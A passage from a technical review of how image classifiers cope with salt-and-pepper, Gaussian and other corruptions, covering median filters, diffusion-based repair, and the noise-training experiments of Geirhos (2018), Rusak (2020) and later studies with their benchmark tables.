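Goodman and Wei's comparison of median and Gaussian filters agrees with a calculation for a uniform surface. If every value carries independent Gaussian noise of strength σ, the average of nine values has a typical error of about 0.33σ. The median of nine has a typical error of about 0.41σ, because it uses the other values only for their order. For salt-and-pepper noise, the median is more accurate. At a density of 10% on mid-grey, the average leaves an error of about 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the median restores the exact value at all but 0.007% of positions.

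The mismatch is worse for a switching filter that replaces only pure black and white values. With Gaussian noise, it would change only the values that clipping had pushed to 0 or 255, leaving nearly all the noise in place. It would do almost nothing to fog or blur. The filter is therefore safe to apply to every picture, but it is useful only against salt-and-pepper noise.

### Resizing and compression before the filter

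Software often shrinks or compresses a picture before it can be filtered. Halving the width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks turns three values of 50 and one of 255 into about 101, and a filter that detects specks by their value of 255 will miss this one. Averaging makes the damage milder but spreads it to a larger share of the values. At a noise density of 10%, about 34% of the blocks contain at least one speck.

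A median filter also works less well after shrinking than before it. On a mid-grey surface with 10% noise, about 16% of the shrunken values would be too bright and another 16% too dark. The 3 × 3 median would then differ from the correct grey at about 1.5% of positions, more than 200 times as often as on the full-size picture, although the errors would be smaller, typically 0.125 instead of 0.5 for a single speck.

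JPEG compression has a similar effect. It stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns with limited precision, so part of a speck's error spreads across the block. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed after the noise is added, so their specks may no longer be exactly black or white. A switching filter tuned to pixel values of 0 and 255 could therefore do worse on the benchmark than on noise generated in memory.

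### Diffusion models as denoisers

Recent work replaces these filters with diffusion models, which learn from photographs how to turn noise back into a plausible picture. Training adds Gaussian noise to a photograph in many small steps, until little of the photograph is left. A network ε learns to estimate the noise in the picture x_t at step t. From this estimate, the model reconstructs the clean picture as

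x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε(x_t) ) / √α_t,

where α_t is the share of the original picture's variance that remains at step t.

A diffusion model repairs a damaged picture by adding Gaussian noise over a number of steps and then removing noise over the same number. The added noise can hide the specks, and the reverse steps fill in detail typical of photographs. Too little added noise leaves the specks recognisable, while too much destroys the object as well.

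DiffPure, a method designed against adversarial perturbations, adds a small amount of noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), from *Back to the Source* (2022), also keeps the result close to the low frequencies of the damaged picture, which preserves the layout of the scene. DDA then combines the classifier's predictions for the damaged and restored pictures. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) extends DDA by restoring four versions of each picture in parallel and periodically dropping those that move away from the labels to which the classifier initially gave high probability.

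Yu and colleagues tested all three methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs. The last row shows SteeringTTA guided by the true label, which is impossible in practice but indicates how well the method could do with better guidance.

| Method | Impulse noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast | Average, 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 30.4% | 21.4% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
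| DiffPure | 4.4% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.9% |
| DDA | 49.6% | 47.8% | 18.6% | 2.8% | 31.1% |
| SteeringTTA | 50.6% | 49.8% | 18.4% | 2.4% | 31.6% |
| SteeringTTA, given the true label | 57.4% | 51.8% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 33.5% |

DDA made ResNet-50 about eight times as accurate under impulse noise without changing the network. Each accuracy figure comes from 500 pictures, so its standard error is up to about 2 points. DDA's gain of almost 44 points is far too large to be chance, but SteeringTTA's one-point lead over DDA could be. DiffPure probably failed because it added too little Gaussian noise to mask the black and white specks.

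DDA did not help with fog or reduced contrast, because it is designed to preserve the low frequencies that these corruptions alter. Yu and colleagues show a picture of a fire salamander covered in artificial frost. ResNet-50 mislabelled the frosted picture but still had the right answer among its top five. After DDA strengthened the frost pattern, ResNet-50 labelled the picture "spider web", and the right answer dropped out of its top 25.

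*GDA* (2024) introduces a method of the same name that guides the diffusion model with additional constraints on the picture's style and content. The paper gives results for each group of corruptions, apparently averaged over all five severities.

| Method, with ResNet-50 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Average accuracy, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 37.3% |
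| DiffPure | 17.0% | 9.3% | 11.4% | 25.6% | 15.8% |
| DDA | 33.4% | 26.8% | 39.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
| GDA | 37.0% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 52.0% | 41.7% |

Here DDA gained about 10 points on noise but lost so much on the other groups that its average was slightly worse than with no treatment. In Yu and colleagues' test, its average rose by almost 13 points. The difference in severity may explain much of this, because an unnecessary repair can spoil a picture that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and at severity 5 the untreated network labels fewer pictures correctly than at milder severities. GDA improved all four groups, but weather by only 1.4 points. Its reported average of 41.7% is lower than the 42.9% mean of its four group figures, but both are above the untreated network's 37.3%.

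Diffusion models also take a lot of computation. SteeringTTA runs 50 reverse steps for each of four versions, which is about 200 passes through the diffusion model per picture. A 3 × 3 median filter only sorts nine numbers at each position.

### Better pictures and better predictions

A denoiser can bring a picture closer to the original without helping the classifier. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of a damaged area's possible originals. If the area might have been fur or grass, this average is smoother than either. The result has a small error but lacks the texture that would have identified the animal.

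As Goodman and Wei enlarged the median window from 3 to 17 pixels, the filtered pictures became less similar to the originals, but accuracy was highest with a window of 11. Choosing the window by similarity to the originals would have meant using 3 pixels and getting a less accurate system.

*Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) restores the picture and predicts its label together, so that each process can guide the other. It compares this approach with restoring the picture first, without regard to the classifier. Its tests replace 15% or 30% of the pixels with random noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise more than adding Gaussian noise to every pixel does. The paper reports an advantage for its method, with MNIST as an exception, and suggests that such simple pictures gain little from coupling the two processes.

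### Deciding when to filter

Because the same treatment can help one picture and harm the next, a system could decide case by case whether to apply it. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose PORTAL, which compares several ways of classifying each batch of pictures. A person labels a few pictures, and PORTAL uses whichever way best matches those labels. The paper's main comparisons use new batch-normalisation statistics and mirrored copies, but predictions from a filtered copy could be compared in the same way.

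The benefit of choosing depends on how often the best choice changes. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-C, new statistics raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under impulse noise from 25.0% to 59.5% but lowered it under JPEG compression from 73.1% to 71.4%. Using new statistics and mirrored copies for every batch gave an average accuracy of 79.65%, compared with 79.26% for PORTAL, so choosing did not help there. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the same fixed treatment reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6% when pictures of one category arrived together, while PORTAL kept it at 51.3%.

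## Training on one noise and testing on another, 2018

Developers can train the classifier on noisy pictures instead of filtering out the noise. But a network trained on one kind of noise may fail on another, much as a filter does. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this with salt-and-pepper and uniform noise in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They also measured how well people recognise distorted pictures, as a standard for judging the networks.

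### The comparison with people

Few people can tell 120 dog breeds apart, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped 207 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short viewing time was meant to make the comparison between people and networks fair, because standard networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas the brain also has feedback connections, which need time to take effect. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

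The team ran twelve such experiments, each with a different distortion, and collected 82,880 trials. In the uniform-noise experiment, five people each saw 1,280 pictures at eight noise levels, so the human accuracy at each level comes from 800 trials. One of the five was an author of the paper.

The same pictures went to three networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The networks did about as well as people on pictures without colour and slightly worse at low contrast, but fell far behind under uniform noise. They also came to favour a few categories as the noise increased. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle". Geirhos and colleagues measured this bias by the entropy of the answers,

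H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + … + q₁₆ log₂ q₁₆),

where qᵢ is the share of answers that name category i. If all 16 categories come up equally often, H is 4 bits, and if the answer is always "bottle", H is 0. People stayed much closer to 4 bits than the networks did.

A NIPS reviewer of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) suggested flattening the network's probabilities and drawing its answer at random from them, so that it would sometimes choose other categories. The paper reports testing this with ResNet-50. Under uniform noise with a range of 0.1, flattening the probabilities until the answers were as varied as people's brought the network's accuracy below 10%, while people reached 75%. The network's second and third choices evidently contained little useful information either.

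All the pictures came from the ImageNet training set, so the three networks had already trained on clean versions of them, which should have helped. To score each everyday category, the team added up a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet categories in it. This favours the larger everyday categories, which ranged from 1 to 109 ImageNet categories. In a later version of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues show that averaging is the correct method. With ResNet-50, adding had understated accuracy by up to 10% in some conditions and overstated it by up to 4% in others, but they say that none of their conclusions change.

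### People and salt-and-pepper noise

None of the twelve experiments used salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about as well with it as with uniform noise, because the two look similar, but they based this only on informal comparisons.

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann showed 48 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and three adults grey pictures with 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels turned black or white. The adults' accuracy fell only moderately and was still fairly high at 35%. The youngest children recognised fewer objects even without noise, but noise reduced their correct answers by about the same proportion as it reduced the adults'. The conditions were easier than in 2018 because participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, had no time limit for answering, and saw only photographs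 that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

Huber and colleagues also tested five networks. Those trained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet pictures typically did far worse than people, but those trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion pictures sometimes did better. The human advantage found in 2018 therefore doesn't hold against every later network. People may still need less experience to reach similar robustness. Even if every eye movement counts as a new picture, 13- to 15-year-olds had seen about 779 million, whereas the network closest to them in robustness had processed 7.2 billion during training.

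### How the networks were trained

For the training experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained every network from scratch, using ResNet-50 with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. They used nine types of picture: clean colour, greyscale, reduced contrast, low-pass filtered, high-pass filtered, phase noise (which shifts a picture's wave patterns against one another), rotated, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise.

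Nine networks were each trained on a single type for 100 passes through the training set. Another nine were trained for 200 passes, eight of them on equal parts of uniform noise and one other type, and the ninth on uniform noise alone. The last two were trained for 200 passes on eight of the nine types, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. The strength of the distortion in each training picture was chosen at random from the levels used in the tests.

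The table gives the accuracy of the networks most relevant to the two noises. The tests used a range of 0.35 for uniform noise and a density of 20% for salt-and-pepper noise. The pictures were greyscale, so the salt-and-pepper noise affected whole pixels.

| Trained on | Clean colour | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
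| Uniform noise, 100 passes | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise, 200 passes | 11.2% | 89.8% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise and clean colour | 97.9% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| Both noises | 10.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| All types except uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| All types except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| People | 88.5% | 45.6% | not tested |

The network trained on uniform noise was far more accurate on that noise than people, who had only about ten minutes of practice before each experiment. The same was true of other distortions. The network trained on low-pass filtered pictures labelled 92.6% of heavily blurred ones correctly, compared with 49.8% for people, and the one trained on reduced contrast reached 89.4% at 5% contrast, compared with 47.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 can therefore learn to handle a severe distortion by training on it.

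Each network trained on one of the two noises was close to guessing on the other. Doubling the training on uniform noise raised accuracy on that noise by 9.5 points but left accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise at 6.2%. More variety in training helped only a little, as the two networks trained on eight types reached 11.0% and 13.6% on the noise left out. The network trained on both noises did well on both, so the two don't conflict.

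### Failure on clean pictures

The networks trained only on noise also failed on clean colour photographs, with 8% to 11% correct. Missing colour doesn't explain this, because they did no better on clean greyscale pictures. The likely reason is contrast. Before adding either noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted the picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% with the rule

new value = 0.3 · old value + 0.35.

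Black became 0.35 and white 0.65, so the noise networks never trained on a full-contrast picture. Some of their training pictures had no noise, but these were low in contrast too. Outdated batch-normalisation statistics may have made the results worse, but Geirhos and colleagues did not recalculate them to check.

This fragility does not fully explain the failure on the other noise. The network trained on uniform noise and clean colour pictures correctly labelled 97.9% of the clean pictures and 84.6% of those with uniform noise, but only 6.2% of those with salt-and-pepper noise.

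Training on one of these two noises gave networks almost no gain on the other, but other distortions did transfer to some extent. Training on low-pass filtered pictures raised accuracy under phase noise from 23.3% to 46.6% and accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 13.1% to 39.8%.

### Two noises of similar size

The size of the disturbance can't explain the failure, because the two test noises are nearly equal in ℓ2 distance. Uniform noise with a range of 0.35 typically changes each value by 0.35/√3 ≈ 0.20. Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% typically changes mid-grey values by about 0.22, and the darkest and brightest values left after the contrast reduction by about 0.23.

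The noises differ in how they spread this change over the picture. Uniform noise alters practically every pixel, by up to 0.35, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves 80% of the pixels unchanged. The contrast reduction had also confined the picture to values between 0.35 and 0.65, so a switching filter could have identified every speck at 0 or 1 as noise without error.

This helps explain why the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise. A network can handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring extreme values and using the intact pixels, but uniform noise leaves hardly any pixels intact.

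The uniform-noise network's failure on salt-and-pepper noise is more puzzling. The obvious way to cope with uniform noise is to average neighbouring pixels, which should also help against specks. An average over nine mid-grey pixels has a typical error of about 0.07 under either kind of noise. If the network had learned only to average neighbouring pixels, it should have scored well above 6.2%.

The network had also seen black and white pixels in training. It had trained on uniform noise with ranges of 0.6 and 0.9, where clipping turned 17.2% and 44.4% of pixels fully black or white. But it had not seen such pixels surrounded by undamaged ones. It had apparently adapted to the particular mixture of values that uniform noise produces.

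### Strong noise in training and testing

The training noise was very strong. The eight densities for salt-and-pepper noise were 0%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%, so half of the training pictures had lost at least half of their pixels. At 95%, only about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture are intact. Training on these pictures would tend to make a network specialise in the noise, since many of them contain little else.

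The lower contrast made the noise even stronger relative to the picture. Stretching a test picture back to full contrast would give the uniform noise a range of 0.35/0.3 ≈ 1.17, more than the whole distance from black to white. For the linear classifier described earlier, reducing the contrast to 30% brings a picture 70% closer to the decision boundary, if uniform grey scores zero. The noise still moves the picture as far as before, so it changes the label more easily. A density of 20% in this experiment is therefore a harsher test than the same density on an ordinary greyscale photograph.

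A test this hard can miss partial transfer. The network trained on clean pictures scored 6.2% and 6.1%, which is no better than guessing. If training on uniform noise helped a network handle salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 5% but not at 20%, the table would look the same. For these two noises, Geirhos and colleagues plot accuracy at every level only for people, the network trained on clean pictures and networks trained on the noise being tested. They report results on the unfamiliar noise at a single level.

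### Learned statistics or tolerance of noise

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training on distorted pictures may not be enough to make networks robust, since nobody can train on every distortion. People can recognise objects through a shower of confetti the first time they see one, but these networks learned each noise separately.

Another NIPS referee found the result unsurprising, because networks should be expected to do badly on data unlike their training data, and asked why they cope with some changes but not others. Greyscale pictures are the clearest exception. The network trained only on colour pictures labelled 87.8% of the greyscale ones correctly, slightly more than people did, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict failure. The paper measures which distortions the benefits of training carry over to, but it doesn't examine the networks' layers to find out why.

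The experiment shows that high accuracy on one noise is no evidence of tolerance for another, even when the two have the same size and look alike to people. A developer who trains a classifier on uniform noise and tests it only on that noise could easily miss a complete failure on salt-and-pepper noise. The most plausible reading of the results is that the networks learned the statistics of their training noise. This reading is best supported for the network trained on both clean pictures and uniform noise.

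Noise training doesn't necessarily make networks this specialized. These networks all had the same basic design, were trained on about a fifth of the usual ImageNet pictures, and were given noise far stronger than most photographs contain. Experiments published in 2020 found that training with more moderate noise helps with other kinds too.

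## Tuned Gaussian noise and learned worst-case noise in training, 2020

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported that training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength more than doubled its accuracy under impulse noise, which was absent from its training. The network also improved on nine of the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise. Two years earlier, Geirhos and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with networks trained on one type of noise failing on another.

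### The recipe

The method starts with a published ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and fine-tunes it as follows:

1. Take a batch of 70 training photographs and leave half of them clean.
2. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value in the other half.
3. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors on the whole batch.

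This took 30 to 90 passes through the training set. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, started at the low value used at the end of the original training.

Rusak and colleagues compared nine values of σ and found that values near 0.5 worked best. Noise at that level is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38, and it turns about 32% of the values in a mid-grey picture fully black or white. They also trained one network on a mixture of the benchmark's five strengths and another on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions.

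The table gives average top-1 accuracy over the five severities, measured on the benchmark's stored files. The speckle figure without noise corruptions is calculated from the rounded results for each corruption.

| Training noise | Clean | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 24% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 57% |
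| Gaussian, five strengths | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 64% |
| Speckle | not given | 46.4% | 44.6% | 49% |

The network trained at σ = 0.5 reached 58% accuracy on Gaussian noise and 57% on impulse noise, so almost all of the benefit carried over. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points.

Gains outside the noise group were smaller and uneven. Accuracy rose by about 11 points for frosted-glass blur, 10 for pixelation and 9 for JPEG compression, but by only 2 for snow. It stayed about the same for brightness and contrast, and fell by about 2 points for fog.

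### Overlap between training and test

The benchmark's rules exclude its 15 test corruptions from training, and Gaussian noise is one of them. Rusak and colleagues therefore put the affected scores in brackets and report a second average without the noise corruptions. About 60% of the ten-point gain on the full benchmark comes from the three noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot and impulse), so the 4.8-point gain on the other twelve is better evidence of general robustness.

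The overlap is easy to see in the five-strength mixture, whose strengths exactly match those of the benchmark's Gaussian noise. The mixture beat training at σ = 0.5 on all three noise corruptions but did worse on the rest. Training on speckle noise avoids a direct overlap, although speckle resembles shot noise because both depend on brightness. Speckle training still raised accuracy under impulse noise from 24% to 49%.

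Rusak and colleagues also used the ImageNet-C test itself to choose σ from the nine strengths, rather than the four extra corruptions that the benchmark supplies for tuning. With so few candidates, this probably inflated the result only slightly. In a separate experiment on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, the best σ was again near 0.5, and average accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%.

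### Why the result differs from 2018

Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to much stronger noise. Relative to picture contrast, the strongest uniform noise of 2018 was more than three times as strong as the Gaussian noise of 2020, mainly because Geirhos and colleagues had first reduced the contrast of their pictures to 30%. The absolute difference is small. After clipping, the 2018 noise, with a range of 0.9, typically changes a mid-grey value by about 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the 2020 noise at σ = 0.5.

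Another difference is that half of every batch was clean pictures, which helps explain why the network kept its clean accuracy. The clean pictures can't by themselves explain the transfer to other noise, because the 2018 network trained on both clean pictures and uniform noise and still failed on salt-and-pepper noise. Rusak and colleagues do not report a run without the clean pictures.

They tested the effect of fine-tuning by also training a ResNet-50 from random weights with Gaussian noise for 120 passes. It did worse than the fine-tuned one, though they don't say by how much. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later research, where fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large collection can make it substantially more robust than training from scratch. In the 2020 experiment, however, the fine-tuned network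 had been pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, so its advantage did not come from seeing additional pictures.

The tests also differed. ImageNet-C averages results over five severities at full contrast, whereas the 2018 comparison across noises used a single harsh setting, which could have hidden partial transfer. Running the 2020 network on the 2018 images would help settle this, but Rusak and colleagues report no such test.

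### Learning the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise is only one of many ways to alter each pixel independently, so Rusak and colleagues trained a very small second network, the generator, to find the kind of noise that most harms the classifier. In *adversarial noise training* (ANT), the generator and the classifier train against each other.

The generator g turns random normal numbers z into noise δ = g(z). Its filters are one pixel wide, so the noise at one pixel doesn't depend on the noise at its neighbours. The photograph isn't part of the generator's input either, which means that it cannot place noise on an animal's head or along an outline. It can only change the distribution from which every pixel's noise comes. With L as the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse, the aim is

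min over classifiers f, max over generators g, of E[ L( f(clip(x + g(z))), y ) ], with ‖g(z)‖₂ = ε.

The noise must have a fixed ℓ2 size ε, because otherwise the generator could always do more damage by making the noise stronger. Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, the average size of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping. Without clipping, the size would be about 194.

Training alternates between improving the generator and improving the classifier. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator and 20% receives noise from earlier versions. The noise from earlier versions keeps the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. The generator can get stuck on one kind of noise, so three times per pass through the training set, a new generator trained from scratch against the current classifier replaces it.

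Removing replay lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below plain Gaussian training. Shrinking the generator from the standard 983 parameters to 12 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 49.5%.

### How much noise it takes to change a label

Rusak and colleagues measured noise tolerance by drawing a random noise pattern for each test picture and increasing its strength until the classifier mislabeled the picture. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the noise at that point.

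| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 | 76.1% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 | 75.9% |
| ANT | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 | 76.0% |

Noise of size 39 typically changes each colour value by 0.10, and noise of size 136.7 by about 0.35. These are distances in a random direction. The nearest misclassified point in any direction is much closer to the picture, as the geometry of the linear classifier predicts.

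Gaussian and uniform noise of the same size harmed all three networks equally. The learned noise needed only about 40% of that size to fool the network trained on clean pictures, even though it also changes each pixel independently. This may be partly because the generator can link a pixel's three colour values, which Gaussian noise changes separately. In the linear example, changing the three values together moved the picture farther towards the decision boundary.

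ANT almost doubled the distance reached by Gaussian training but raised benchmark accuracy only modestly, from 49.4% to 51.1% on all corruptions and from 47.1% to 47.7% on those without noise. Under impulse noise, ANT reached 64% accuracy, no better than the simple mixture of five Gaussian strengths, but it was 2.5 points more accurate than the mixture on the other corruptions.

The method also raised a DenseNet-121's accuracy from 42.1% to 50.3% on the full benchmark and from 44.0% to 46.8% with the noise corruptions excluded.

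### Comparison with AugMix and stylised pictures

AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each photograph, was the strongest published method for ResNet-50 in the comparison. Another method trained the network on both ordinary photographs and "stylised" ones, repainted in the textures of other pictures so that the network has to rely more on shape. Rusak and colleagues also combined stylised pictures with a version of ANT whose generator can produce noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels within a 3 × 3 square.

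| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 37% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 38% |
| ANT | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 64% |
| ANT, linked pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 64% |
| ANT, linked pixels, and stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 60% |

Noise training was clearly better than AugMix on salt-and-pepper noise, by 26 points in ANT's case. AugMix was better on most other corruptions, including motion blur (54% compared with 43%) and reduced contrast (51% compared with 43%), and it raised clean accuracy. The best combined method barely beat AugMix on non-noise corruptions, and its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

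The overlap problem also affects other methods. AugMix's designers removed several operations that resembled test corruptions but kept posterise, which reduces the number of brightness levels. Rusak and colleagues point out that its results look much like JPEG compression, one of the 15 tests. They consider their own generator with linked pixels different enough from the test noise to report its score without brackets. That is debatable, because the generators start out producing Gaussian noise, and the version with linked pixels gained as much on the noise corruptions as the version without them.

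### What ordinary adversarial training does to corrupted pictures

In adversarial training, an attack searches for a small change to each training picture that makes the current network misclassify it, and the network then learns to label the changed picture correctly. Unlike ANT's generator, the attack can coordinate its changes across the whole picture.

On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that two published networks trained to resist the worst small change were more vulnerable to random changes. Ford and colleagues had earlier found that such training brought an overall improvement on CIFAR-10-C. The ResNet-152 in the table also has a component added to remove noise from its internal feature maps.

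| Network and training | Average | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C, clean | 39.2% | 23.8% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C, adversarial | 29.1% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C, clean | 45.0% | 29.6% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 60.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C, adversarial | 35.0% | 24.8% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 58.0% |
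| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C, clean | 76.3% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 77.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C, adversarial | 80.9% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 85.4% |

Much of the ImageNet loss was present before any corruption. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 60.5% of clean pictures correctly, about 15 points fewer than the ordinary network, and its average loss on corrupted pictures was about 10 points. Lower clean accuracy alone can't explain the losses on fog and contrast, which were more than 30 points. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on fog and contrast in both datasets, but on impulse noise it helped with small pictures and hurt with large ones.

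Universal adversarial training uses a single perturbation for all images instead of a new one for each. It raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 21.1% to 22.2% and its accuracy under impulse noise from 7.7% to 16.2%, but lowered its accuracy in fog from 18.1% to 4.3%.

Noise training gives some protection against perturbations chosen by an attacker. When an attack could change each colour value by at most 0.001 (about a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and far too small to see), the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 18.1% accuracy. Training with σ = 0.5 raised this to 28.1% and ANT raised it to 28.6%, while the adversarially trained network reached 58.5%.

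### The effect of JPEG compression

A network can learn to handle noisy pictures generated in memory and still fail on the same pictures after JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues found this with Inception v3, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch. They added noise to every training picture, at a strength drawn at random between 0 and σ = 0.4. They tested the network on corruptions generated in memory and on the benchmark's stored JPEG files.

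Rusak and colleagues repeated the test on the stored files with a pretrained Inception v3. They fine-tuned it, keeping half of each batch clean and fixing σ at 0.4.

| Experiment and test pictures | Training | Impulse noise | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, in memory | clean | 38.0% | 40.3% | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Ford, in memory | noise | 66.4% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 39.0% |
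| Ford, stored JPEGs | clean | 34.7% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 35.9% |
| Ford, stored JPEGs | noise | 37.7% | 40.3% | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| Rusak, stored JPEGs | clean | 38.5% | 42.0% | 42.2% | 41.0% |
| Rusak, stored JPEGs | noise | 59.4% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 43.0% |

In the first experiment, noise training improved accuracy under impulse noise by 28.4 points on images held in memory but by only 3.0 points on the stored JPEGs. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on images in memory to 10% on the JPEGs. It labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52%, though the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

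Before compression, the noise in each value is independent of the noise in its neighbours, as it was in training. JPEG compression spreads errors across each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which makes them correlated. The network from the first experiment had apparently learned to handle only independent noise. This failure resembles those of 2018, except that the unfamiliar noise here was the training noise after light compression.

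The second experiment shows that noise training doesn't have to fail in this way. Its network also trained on noise added in memory, yet it gained 20.9 points on compressed impulse noise. Unlike the first network, it was pretrained, had clean pictures in every training batch, and trained on noise of a fixed strength. Because the networks differed in all three ways, the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

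If a camera's faulty sensor produces specks and the camera then saves the photograph as a JPEG, tests on uncompressed noise can greatly overstate how well a noise-trained classifier will work.

### Fog, contrast and clean accuracy

On images corrupted in memory, the noise training of Ford and colleagues lowered average accuracy by about 6 points for both fog and reduced contrast. The losses grew with severity. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6% for fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% for reduced contrast. On the stored, compressed files, the average losses almost disappeared, partly because compression had already lowered the accuracy of the network trained on clean images.

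The losses were larger on CIFAR-10-C. Training with σ up to 0.1 raised accuracy under impulse noise from 53.3% to 81.5% but lowered it under reduced contrast from 92.2% to 58.9%. At the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. The low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues similarly helped against noise but hurt in fog and low contrast. Noise training may likewise push a network to ignore fine detail and depend on coarse differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken.

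These losses also depend on how the network is trained. The fine-tuned networks of 2020 lost little or no accuracy in fog and low contrast, and they kept their accuracy on clean pictures. The fine-tuned Inception v3 improved on clean pictures, from 77.2% to 78.1%. In the version trained from scratch, clean accuracy fell as the noise grew stronger, from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% with σ up to 0.4 and 72.4% with σ up to 0.8.

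### Salt-and-pepper noise in the training data

Data augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). In a January 2026 study, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues asked how many noisy pictures a training set needs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the share of training pictures with salt-and-pepper noise from 0% to 100%. They tested noise densities of 5%, 10% and 20% and repeated every run ten times.

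Without noisy training pictures, the network correctly labelled about 25% of pictures with a noise density of 20%. When 10% to 20% of the training pictures contained noise, accuracy rose to about 91%, and adding more noisy pictures helped little. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 92% after training at the lowest noise density and about 91% after training at the highest. A developer who knows which noise to expect can therefore get most of the benefit from a small share of noisy training pictures.

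The study doesn't test whether the benefit transfers to other noise or densities, since each network was trained and tested on the same noise at the same density. The 2018 networks also did well under those conditions. CIFAR-10's ten categories are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, so the loss of accuracy on clean pictures may not be as small on ImageNet.

### Noise with occasional extreme values

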